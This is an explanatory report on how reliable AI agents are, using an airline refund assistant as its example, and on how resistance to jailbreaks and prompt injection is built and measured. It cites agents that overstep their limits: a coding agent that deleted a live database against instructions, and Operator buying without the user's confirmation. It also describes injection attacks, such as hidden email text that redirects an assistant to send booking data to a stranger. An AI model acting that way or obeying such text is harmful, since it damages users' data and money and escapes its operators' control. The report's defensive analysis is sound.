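This matters more if repeated errors are common, and experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that they make up a larger share of a model's errors as models grow. For example, if a small model made 30 unstable and 10 repeated errors, semantic entropy would miss a quarter of its errors. If a larger model made 10 of each, semantic entropy would miss half, even though the larger model made fewer errors overall.

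Ding's rough figure for GPT-4.1 is consistent with this. On science questions as hard as those in the experiment, an answer that more than 80% of the samples agreed on would have been wrong almost half the time.

On many questions, agreement between a model's repeated answers is still a sign that they are right. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues at OpenAI asked models the same factual questions 100 times and found that the answers a model gave more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, how often it gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was right, so an answer it gave 80% of the time was right about 80% of the time. These results may differ because of the questions used. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday can guess any of 365 dates, so its guesses tend to vary, whereas a tempting mistake in a science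 problem can lead it to the same wrong answer every time.

The percentage of confident errors therefore varies by model and task, so an airline would have to measure the rate for its own assistant. It could take the refund questions that the assistant answers the same way every time and have a person check a sample of those answers against the policy.

### What search and documents change

A search tool or a set of documents lets a model answer questions about facts it never learned or learned wrongly. Google's FACTS benchmark gives some idea of how much this helps. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it has 3,513 public examples and a private set, divided into four tests: answering questions from memory, with web search, from a supplied document, and about images. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four. The table uses figures from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark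 Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* and leaves out the image test.

| Model | From memory | With web search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

Hacks/Hackers is a second-hand source, but its figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 average to 68.8 and 61.8, which match the overall scores in The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*.

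The model with the lowest score from memory had the most to gain from search. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus is about 46 points from memory and 11 with search. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure what search adds. The scores also count abstentions as failures, so Claude, at 30.6%, did not necessarily give false answers to the other 69.4% of questions. All three models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

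Even with search, these models failed on 16% to 27% of the questions. One reason is that a model needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know what the letters stand for might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and read the wrong pages. Handa and Azad observed that models can also find the right passages but fail to combine them.

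An assistant that retrieves only one page may report it accurately and still mislead the passenger, because the page can be wrong or contradict another one. With retrieval, whoever maintains the documents becomes partly responsible for the answer.

Finally, retrieval helps only if the model uses it. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model with a poor sense of what it knows may skip a search when it needs one. For work with tools, they recommend models that know little but abstain often, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. This means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on 62%. If it searched whenever it would otherwise have abstained, it could look up most of what it didn't know, but it would still get that 22% wrong without searching.

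GPT-5.5 would gain much less from this arrangement, because it abstained or gave a partial answer on only 6% of the questions. An airline can avoid the problem by making its assistant look up the policy for every refund question, however confident the model is. The assistant then depends less on the model's ability to detect its own limits, although it still has to say when the policy has no rule for partner flights.

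## How reliably agents repeat a task

An agent is a language model that acts over several steps through tools such as a database. An airline's assistant is an agent if it can find a booking, check the flight date and pay a refund as well as answer questions. Its mistakes then have effects outside the conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation.

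Developers usually report an agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes. But an airline's agent with an 80% success rate on refund claims might complete the same 80 claims out of 100 every time, or it might have an 80% chance of completing each claim. In the first case, the airline can find out which 20 claims the agent can't handle and give them to its staff, but in the second, any claim can go wrong.

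### Success in every run and success in any run

If an agent completes a task with probability $p$ and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs (pass@k) and the chance of success in all of them (pass^k) are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and five runs, the agent has a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k suits the airline better, because five passengers with the same claim get one attempt each. An agent that always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 scores 80% on both measures, so a large gap between the two scores is a sign of inconsistency.

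According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, pass^k comes from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools for changing a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

### Fifteen models and four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They also used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files.

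Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions by paraphrasing each task five ways, making tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, or changing the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and had GPT-4o check the record of its actions for broken rules.

They sort the results into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Scores run from 0 to 1. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard that averages scores from the two benchmarks.

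| Dimension | What it measures | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, steps and cost | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, format changes and paraphrases | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 0.77–1.00 |

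The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because a good average could hide a rare disaster. "Safety" here means limited damage during ordinary work, since the study doesn't test attacks.

### Outcome consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs on a task, the variance of its results is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Outcome consistency divides the variance by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

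$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2.$$

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The scale is symmetrical, so an agent that always fails also scores 1. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

An earlier preprint of the study got this calculation wrong. For pass-or-fail results, its variance estimate was too large by a factor of $K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs. The preprint divided this estimate by the largest variance possible at the same success rate. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the formula produced a negative score, which the software changed to 0. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs therefore got the same score as one that succeeded in three. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the final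 paper corrects it.

The corrected scores are still low for some of the newest models. GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, and an outcome consistency of 0.60 according to the matching row on the *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Since a task with mixed results loses at most 0.96 points, the model must have succeeded in some runs and failed in others on at least two in five tasks. The same figures imply that it succeeded in all five runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

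Outcome consistency depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. If an agent's average success rate is $A$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2A-1)^2$. The least accurate agent on GAIA succeeded in only 12.9% of its runs, so it was certain to score at least 0.55, while the lowest possible score for GPT-5.5 was 0.07. The least accurate agent actually scored 0.84, the same as the most accurate one, which had a success rate of 79.2%, because it failed about as consistently as the other succeeded.

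Rabanser and colleagues found, surprisingly, that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. But some small models may look consistent because they rarely succeed. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't let users choose it. Those models ran at their default settings, which may have made them vary more. A fairer comparison would match models by accuracy and settings.

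Five runs is also a small sample for measuring consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task ought to score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because some tasks will, by luck, have the same result in all five runs. The researchers say they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate what would happen in others. An airline needs that estimate, and the published scores are slightly too high to serve as one.

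### Steps and costs

Two runs can reach the same outcome by different steps. For example, the assistant might look up the booking, check the policy and reply in one run, but check the policy before looking up the booking in another. The study compares such runs in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. Both runs contain the same three actions, so their consistency is a perfect 1. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here that takes two edits for three steps, so the consistency is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

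On the dashboard, agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 for types of action and 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Rabanser and colleagues infer that agents choose similar actions reliably but don't plan them in a stable order. But part of the gap comes from the formulas. Choosing different actions lowers both scores, while changing only their order lowers just the order score, so the order score can never be higher. Order also matters more for some actions than for others. The airline needs its assistant to check the flight date before paying, but probably doesn't care whether it reads the booking or the policy first.

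To measure how much resource use varies, the study divides the standard deviation of each resource, such as money or time, by its mean. It averages these ratios and converts the average $v$ into a score of $e^{-v}$. If a refund claim costs 20 cents to process on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the score for money alone is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. Scores on GAIA ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, and most models' resource use became less predictable on harder tasks.

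### Tool faults and paraphrases

The robustness score is the share of its original accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or tasks are paraphrased, capped at 1. On the GAIA benchmark, the median agent scored 1.00 with faulty tools, 1.00 with altered formats and 0.82 with paraphrased tasks. Scores on paraphrased tasks ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. With a score of 0.82, an agent that completes 60% of the original tasks would complete about 49% of the paraphrased ones.

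Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures well but are sensitive to wording. However, the fault test may be easier than it looks. In the paper's outline of the software, the software automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time. With 20% of calls failing initially, the agent would receive an error on about 2% of its calls ($0.2 \times 0.105$), and about four in five runs of a ten-call task would contain no visible error. In the paper's text, the agent makes the retries itself, so the real software may have worked differently. If it followed the outline, the high scores are weak evidence that agents recover well from faults.

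The format changes were also fairly mild. In one τ-bench example, a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" and a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber". The study didn't test larger changes such as a new database structure or a new version of a tool.

The paraphrases included typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments as well as new phrasing. Romanou and colleagues found that typos hurt most models' performance on exam questions more than clean paraphrases did, so some of the loss here may come from spelling. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The automatic filter removed formatting errors and texts shorter than ten characters, but it wouldn't catch a paraphrase that changed the task.

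On τ-bench, paraphrasing only slightly reduced most leading models' accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline's agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may search for the wrong thing and build on what it finds. This is encouraging for the airline if it gives its assistant only a few tools. But the score uses total accuracy, so it can miss changes in individual results.

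### An agent's confidence in its own work

An unreliable agent is easier to use if it can tell when it has failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with the results in three ways.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and success on average. The study sorts tasks into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with its success rate $\bar{y}_b$, where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in the group and $N$ the total:

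$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\big|.$$

Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. The Brier score combines both properties. If $c_i$ is the confidence on task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

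Suppose two assistants each handle ten claims and get eight right.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the eight successes | 80% | 90% |
| Confidence on the two failures | 80% | 40% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help the airline find the two mistakes. With Assistant B, the airline could have a person check every claim rated below 50% and catch both.

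Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate agent scored only 0.57. That agent's Brier score was 0.80, but it would have scored higher, at about 0.84, if it had stated its average success rate of 79% as its confidence on every task. Only two of the 15 agents did clearly better on GAIA than they would have with this method, and one did roughly as well. An agent doesn't know its success rate in advance, but a company that has tested it does, so most of these confidence ratings would tell the company little more.

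The τ-bench results are less encouraging than the upward trend suggests, because every agent was overconfident. Keeping only the tasks with the highest confidence worked no better than keeping tasks at random, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it helped modestly.

Rabanser and colleagues relied on the agents' own ratings because customers of commercial models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities. The test is therefore realistic, but it doesn't show that agents lack the information needed to detect their failures. A separate program with access to a model's internal signals might detect more of them, as Nguyen and colleagues found for unanswerable questions. The rating also comes after the task, when the assistant may already have paid the refund, so the airline would need to ask for it before the payment step.

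### Incorrect charges and refunds

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An assistant that breaks a rule in 6% of conversations, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.97. So does an assistant that breaks rules in 3% of conversations, always with the maximum severity of 1.

Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation for every model was an incorrect charge or refund, which would worry the airline. The other rules covered unauthorised changes to bookings, identity checks and customers who talk the agent out of a policy.

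These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement and on how the researchers convert its ratings into weights. GPT-4o rates severity from 0 to 10. The scale describes 6 to 8 as "high" and gives personal data exposure as an example, but the conversion treats these ratings as medium and gives them half the maximum weight. An airline that faces fines for leaking passenger data might reasonably give such leaks more weight.

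### How small the gains in reliability are

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' reliability improved only slightly over about two years in which their accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

Reliability lags behind accuracy by less than the raw ranges imply, because the two scales differ. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1. The least accurate agent was also the least reliable, but it still scored 0.69, partly because it failed consistently. The best reliability score was 58% of the way from 0.69 to a perfect score, while the best accuracy was 76% of the way from 16.7% to 100%.

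The results also depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.5 had an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and apparently 0.84 on τ-bench. Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and with only 26 tasks on τ-bench, a single task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which adopts the four dimensions, warns that agents' rankings can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the choice of judge. It recommends separating overall differences between agents from cases where an agent happens to suit particular tasks.

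The researchers used one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps, for each benchmark. A different scaffold could change the scores, and faults in one can distort them. While preparing the final version, the Princeton group found that the GAIA scaffold let agents access the correct answers in a file and in online copies of the test. It also lacked a component for reading Excel spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that required reading one. Under the corrected formula, failing such a task in all five runs would have counted as perfect consistency. The group fixed these problems before the final results.

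### Errors over many steps

An agent with a high success rate on each step can fail often on a long task. If each step succeeds with probability $q$ and any failure ruins the result, a task with $n$ steps succeeds with probability $q^n$. At 99% per step, an agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. To complete 90% of hundred-step tasks, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

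Real agents don't fit this formula exactly, because they can notice and correct errors. If the agent in the example corrected half of its mistakes, it would complete 61% of the hundred-step tasks instead of 37%. Errors can also make later errors more likely. An assistant that opens the wrong passenger's booking will probably get the flight date, the amount and the confirmation email wrong as well. Rabanser and colleagues mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which invented facts and became hostile in long conversations in 2023, until Microsoft limited their length.

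GAIA gives only limited evidence about the effect of task length. Its easiest tasks take one or two steps and its hardest take six or more. All the models were less accurate on the hardest tasks, but outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others. Models that nearly always fail the hardest tasks get more consistent outcomes on them, which may explain part of this pattern. The hardest tasks also need more tools and more complicated reasoning, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to length alone.

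Rabanser and colleagues list reliability over hours or days as an open problem. Most current tests last minutes. Researchers would need to measure how an agent's notes and memory drift from the facts, and whether the agent can return to an earlier state after a mistake. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability to the four dimensions for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory. For the airline, this might mean that the assistant prepares refunds but a separate system pays them an hour later, so that somebody can cancel a wrong one.

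### Would a more capable agent need separate tests?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability will follow from accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. The objection also largely holds just below perfect accuracy, because an agent with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96 on outcome consistency. At 80% accuracy the minimum is only 0.36, and most of the agents in the study were less accurate than that.

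The objection does not hold for robustness, even if an agent completes 100% of tasks in their original wording. The agent could still fail when a passenger makes a typo, and tests that use only the original wording would not detect this.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that helps people brainstorm should not produce the same ideas every time, and one that tries different routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out the measures that don't suit them. That is reasonable, but leaving measures out makes the overall score less useful for comparing agents. Consistency can also fall as an agent improves. If the assistant goes from never handling a certain type of claim correctly to succeeding one time in five, its outcome consistency on that type of claim falls from 1 to 0.36.

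How reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can use a coding agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in an airline's agent that pays refunds without review. Five successful runs are not enough to rule out that rate, since an agent that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five. To be 95% confident that the agent mishandles a given refund claim less than 1% of the time, the airline would have to run it on that claim about 300 times without a failure.

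## How resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection is built and measured

In a jailbreak, such as the supervisor trick, a user tries to get the model to break the rules of its developer or the company that runs it, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user. For example, a passenger might ask the assistant to read an email from her hotel and claim her expenses, but hidden text in the email tells the assistant to send her booking details to a stranger.

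An assistant can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but refusal is a poor response to an injection because it protects the passenger's data without getting her expenses paid. The assistant should ignore the hidden text and finish the claim. Injections can also reach many victims at once. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that one piece of text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it.

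### Defences in the model and around it

Developers combine several defences so that an attack that gets past one may still be stopped by another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence in depth. Some defences change the model's weights, while others change only the software around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* likewise separates safety training from product-level measures such as restricted network access.

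| Defence | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model which requests to decline | The model |
| Reasoning about rules | Has the model work out which rule applies before it answers | The model, at the cost of longer processing |
| Priority among instructions | Teaches the model whose instructions to follow in a conflict | The model, with labels from the software around it |
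| Classifiers | Screen inputs, outputs and actions | The surrounding system |
| Limits on actions | Restrict what an agent can reach or do | The surrounding system |

An airline that rents its model can add classifiers and limits on actions itself, but it depends on the developer for the rest.

Preference pairs teach a model to decline plainly forbidden requests. To prepare it for disguised ones, developers use adversarial training. A person or program attacks the model, the developer trains the model on the attacks that worked, and the cycle repeats on the new version. OpenAI has automated this for prompt injection with an attacking model called GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red trains alongside several defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders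 earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. If completing the task weren't required, a defender could do well by refusing everything. Adversarial training does not guarantee resistance to attacks that differ from those in training.

Developers can also train a model to recall the relevant rule and apply it to the request before answering. With the supposed supervisor, the assistant might note that a chat message doesn't prove the sender's job. The evidence on reasoning is mixed. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that, in Cisco's tests, switching on reasoning cut the success rate of attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast over several messages from 88.3% to 43.5%. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, injections succeeded less often with reasoning on in coding tasks (7.0% against 17.4%)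 but more often in a web browser (31.5% against 17.8%). Both companies switched reasoning in general on or off, so their tests don't isolate the effect of reasoning about rules.

Priority among instructions matters because a language model receives the airline's instructions, the passenger's message and the hotel's email as one sequence of tokens. The software marks where each part comes from, and the developer trains the model to follow the more trusted source in a conflict. OpenAI calls this the instruction hierarchy and tests how well its models rank three classes of message. The model learns to respect the markers in training, which doesn't guarantee that it will. It also shouldn't ignore every instruction in a document, because the passenger may ask it to follow the steps in an email about filing a claim.

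Classifiers can check the user's request, the model's answer, or both. Anthropic also runs "probes" that inspect web pages and other tool results before the model acts on them. Its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. Developers can send a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks meant for Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

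Anthropic says the two layers of auto mode fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. If each layer missed 5% of attacks, 0.25% would get past both if the misses were unrelated, but 5% would if both layers missed the same attacks. Checking at different points makes unrelated misses more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

Limits on actions can work even when an attack fools the model. If the airline's software pays refunds only to the card that bought the ticket, hidden text can't redirect the money. Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts what untrusted data can influence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES's protection against injections as deterministic, meaning it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Such a guarantee extends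 only to the actions the rules cover, and strict rules make an agent less useful. For example, an assistant that could never act on an email's contents couldn't claim the amount on the hotel's emailed bill.

### Why attack success rates mislead

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of attacked requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success on every request, 100 attempts per request will succeed at least once on about 63% of requests, since $1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. But if the attack always works on 1% of requests and never on the others, 100 attempts per request will succeed on just 1% of requests.

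Real tests usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If an attack on request $j$ succeeds with probability $q_j$ on each independent try, the share of $n$ requests that fail within $k$ tries is on average

$$B(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-q_j)^k\big], \qquad p \;\le\; B(k) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^k,$$

where $p$ is the average of the $q_j$. The upper limit applies when all requests are equally vulnerable. An attacker who learns from his failures can exceed it, because his tries are no longer independent.

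The table compares this limit with published results for prompt injection. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI systems.

| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
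| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, 2025 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

All the results are below the limit, so some scenarios were probably much more vulnerable than others. Even so, an attacker with 100 tries against Opus 4.5 was about 13 times as likely to succeed as one with a single try.

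In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. It succeeded on 0.54% of tries, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. The 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the scenarios, and a developer would learn more from examining the one where the attack worked.

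Attack success rates also depend on which attacks the tester counts. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered. If an agent opens a malicious page half the time and then follows its instructions 2% of the time, this method gives a rate of 2%, while the user's risk is 1%. The 2% figure better measures the model's own resistance, but an airline that used it to predict losses would overestimate them.

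### Opponents who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks that somebody has already found. Developers can train on similar ones, and a model may learn to resist them without becoming much harder to attack in new ways. Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting results from one Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been near the maximum score for several releases. OpenAI writes in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

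Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, is harder but still uses a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan built it with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Across 28 scenarios, participants in a competition looked for attacks that could lead to stolen data, deleted files or unauthorised payments. The benchmark keeps 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. Anthropic warns that the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the others, because the participants had attacked that model directly. By the same reasoning, newer models' scores may overstate their robustness, since nobody in the competition could adapt an attack to them.

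How much progress appears can also depend on the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. On the Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections, the chance of a successful attack within 15 tries fell only from 20.8% to 20.0%. Both results may be correct, but a customer who saw only OpenAI's would expect much more protection against malicious web pages than the Gray Swan benchmark showed.

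Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, did well on the fixed benchmark, where attacks succeeded within 15 tries 2.6% of the time. In Anthropic's browser test, which used attacks by professional testers, at least one of ten tries succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios, or 55%. Adaptation may not explain the whole gap, because browsing may be harder to protect than the mix of tasks in the benchmark. Still, the benchmark score alone would have understated the risk in a browser.

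An adaptive test can be too easy or too hard for the model. For its coding test, Anthropic trained the automated attacker against earlier models before using it on Opus 5, so the attacker had no chance to learn the new model's weaknesses. But it had practised on the same 40 scenarios and got 200 tries at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent and may get caught after repeated failures.

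Attackers can also adapt within a conversation. Cisco sent 15 commercial models 30,090 single messages and held 1,456 conversations with them, totaling 6,986 messages. Cisco calls all of these attacks prompt injections, but its testers wrote as users trying to get forbidden content, so most would count as jailbreaks in this report. The conversations averaged 4.8 messages, so the last column of the table shows the success rate that 4.8 independent tries would produce at the single-message rate.

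| Model | Single message | Conversation | Expected from 4.8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |

Cisco concludes that single-message tests don't reflect how real attackers work. Against GPT-5.4, attacks in conversations were about twice as effective as extra tries alone would suggest. Against Opus 4.6 and Grok, extra tries could explain nearly all of the increase in success over single messages. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the average conversation length may not hold for every model. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, attacks succeeded less often in conversations (30.9%) than in single messages (64.9%).

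Cisco also criticises system cards for relying on single-message tests, though this is less true of recent cards. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes conversations in which a simulated user gradually pushes towards harm, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a separate section on jailbreaks over several turns.

### Recent results for jailbreaks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time, in September 2026. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training methods, so the result is mainly evidence about the model rather than the classifiers around it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra applies a stricter standard to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

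Anthropic tests the model and its safeguards together. Its automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to Opus 5 per task, is notified when a safeguard blocks it, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else. An attack counts as a success only if a program confirms that it achieved a specific harmful goal on a simulated computer, which excludes answers that sound dangerous but don't work. Anthropic describes the success rate as very low.

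Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the example tasks, with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours without completing any, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan failed with 150 tries per task. These tests covered an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic considers representative.

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. This measure has an advantage over a success rate on a fixed test because the experts can change their approach whenever something fails. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart. According to UKTN (2025), the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of forbidden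 request, rose from minutes to several hours. But the Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

The 40-fold difference applies only to certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the Institute's red team says that jailbreaking a model for other requests takes about ten minutes, because companies have concentrated on some kinds of misuse. A model can therefore look robust in its system card while users easily get it to produce offensive text. Jailbreaking times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours.

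In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the lab's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, less than a day's work for an expert. If the method keeps working, an attacker can reuse it or pass it on without spending that time again. Developers can reduce this risk by finding such methods and blocking them quickly.

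### Recent results for prompt injection

On the Gray Swan benchmark, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 tries, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, and its smaller versions, Terra and Luna, scored 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and rival models through public services that may include them. If they do, the comparison understates Anthropic's lead.

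The later Opus 5.5 roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and that most of its remaining weakness was in tasks where it operated a screen.

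Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports second-hand that OpenAI's October model GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. The scores can't be compared with Anthropic's figures, because the attacks are different.

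Safeguards around the model greatly reduced successful attacks in the browser test. When Opus 5 used reasoning, attacks succeeded within ten tries in 11 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Auto mode helped the weaker Opus 4.8 even more, reducing successful attempts from about 406 out of 1,290 to one. In the coding test, probes alone cut the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to four for Opus 5, but the number rose from eight to 11 for Mythos 5, possibly by chance.

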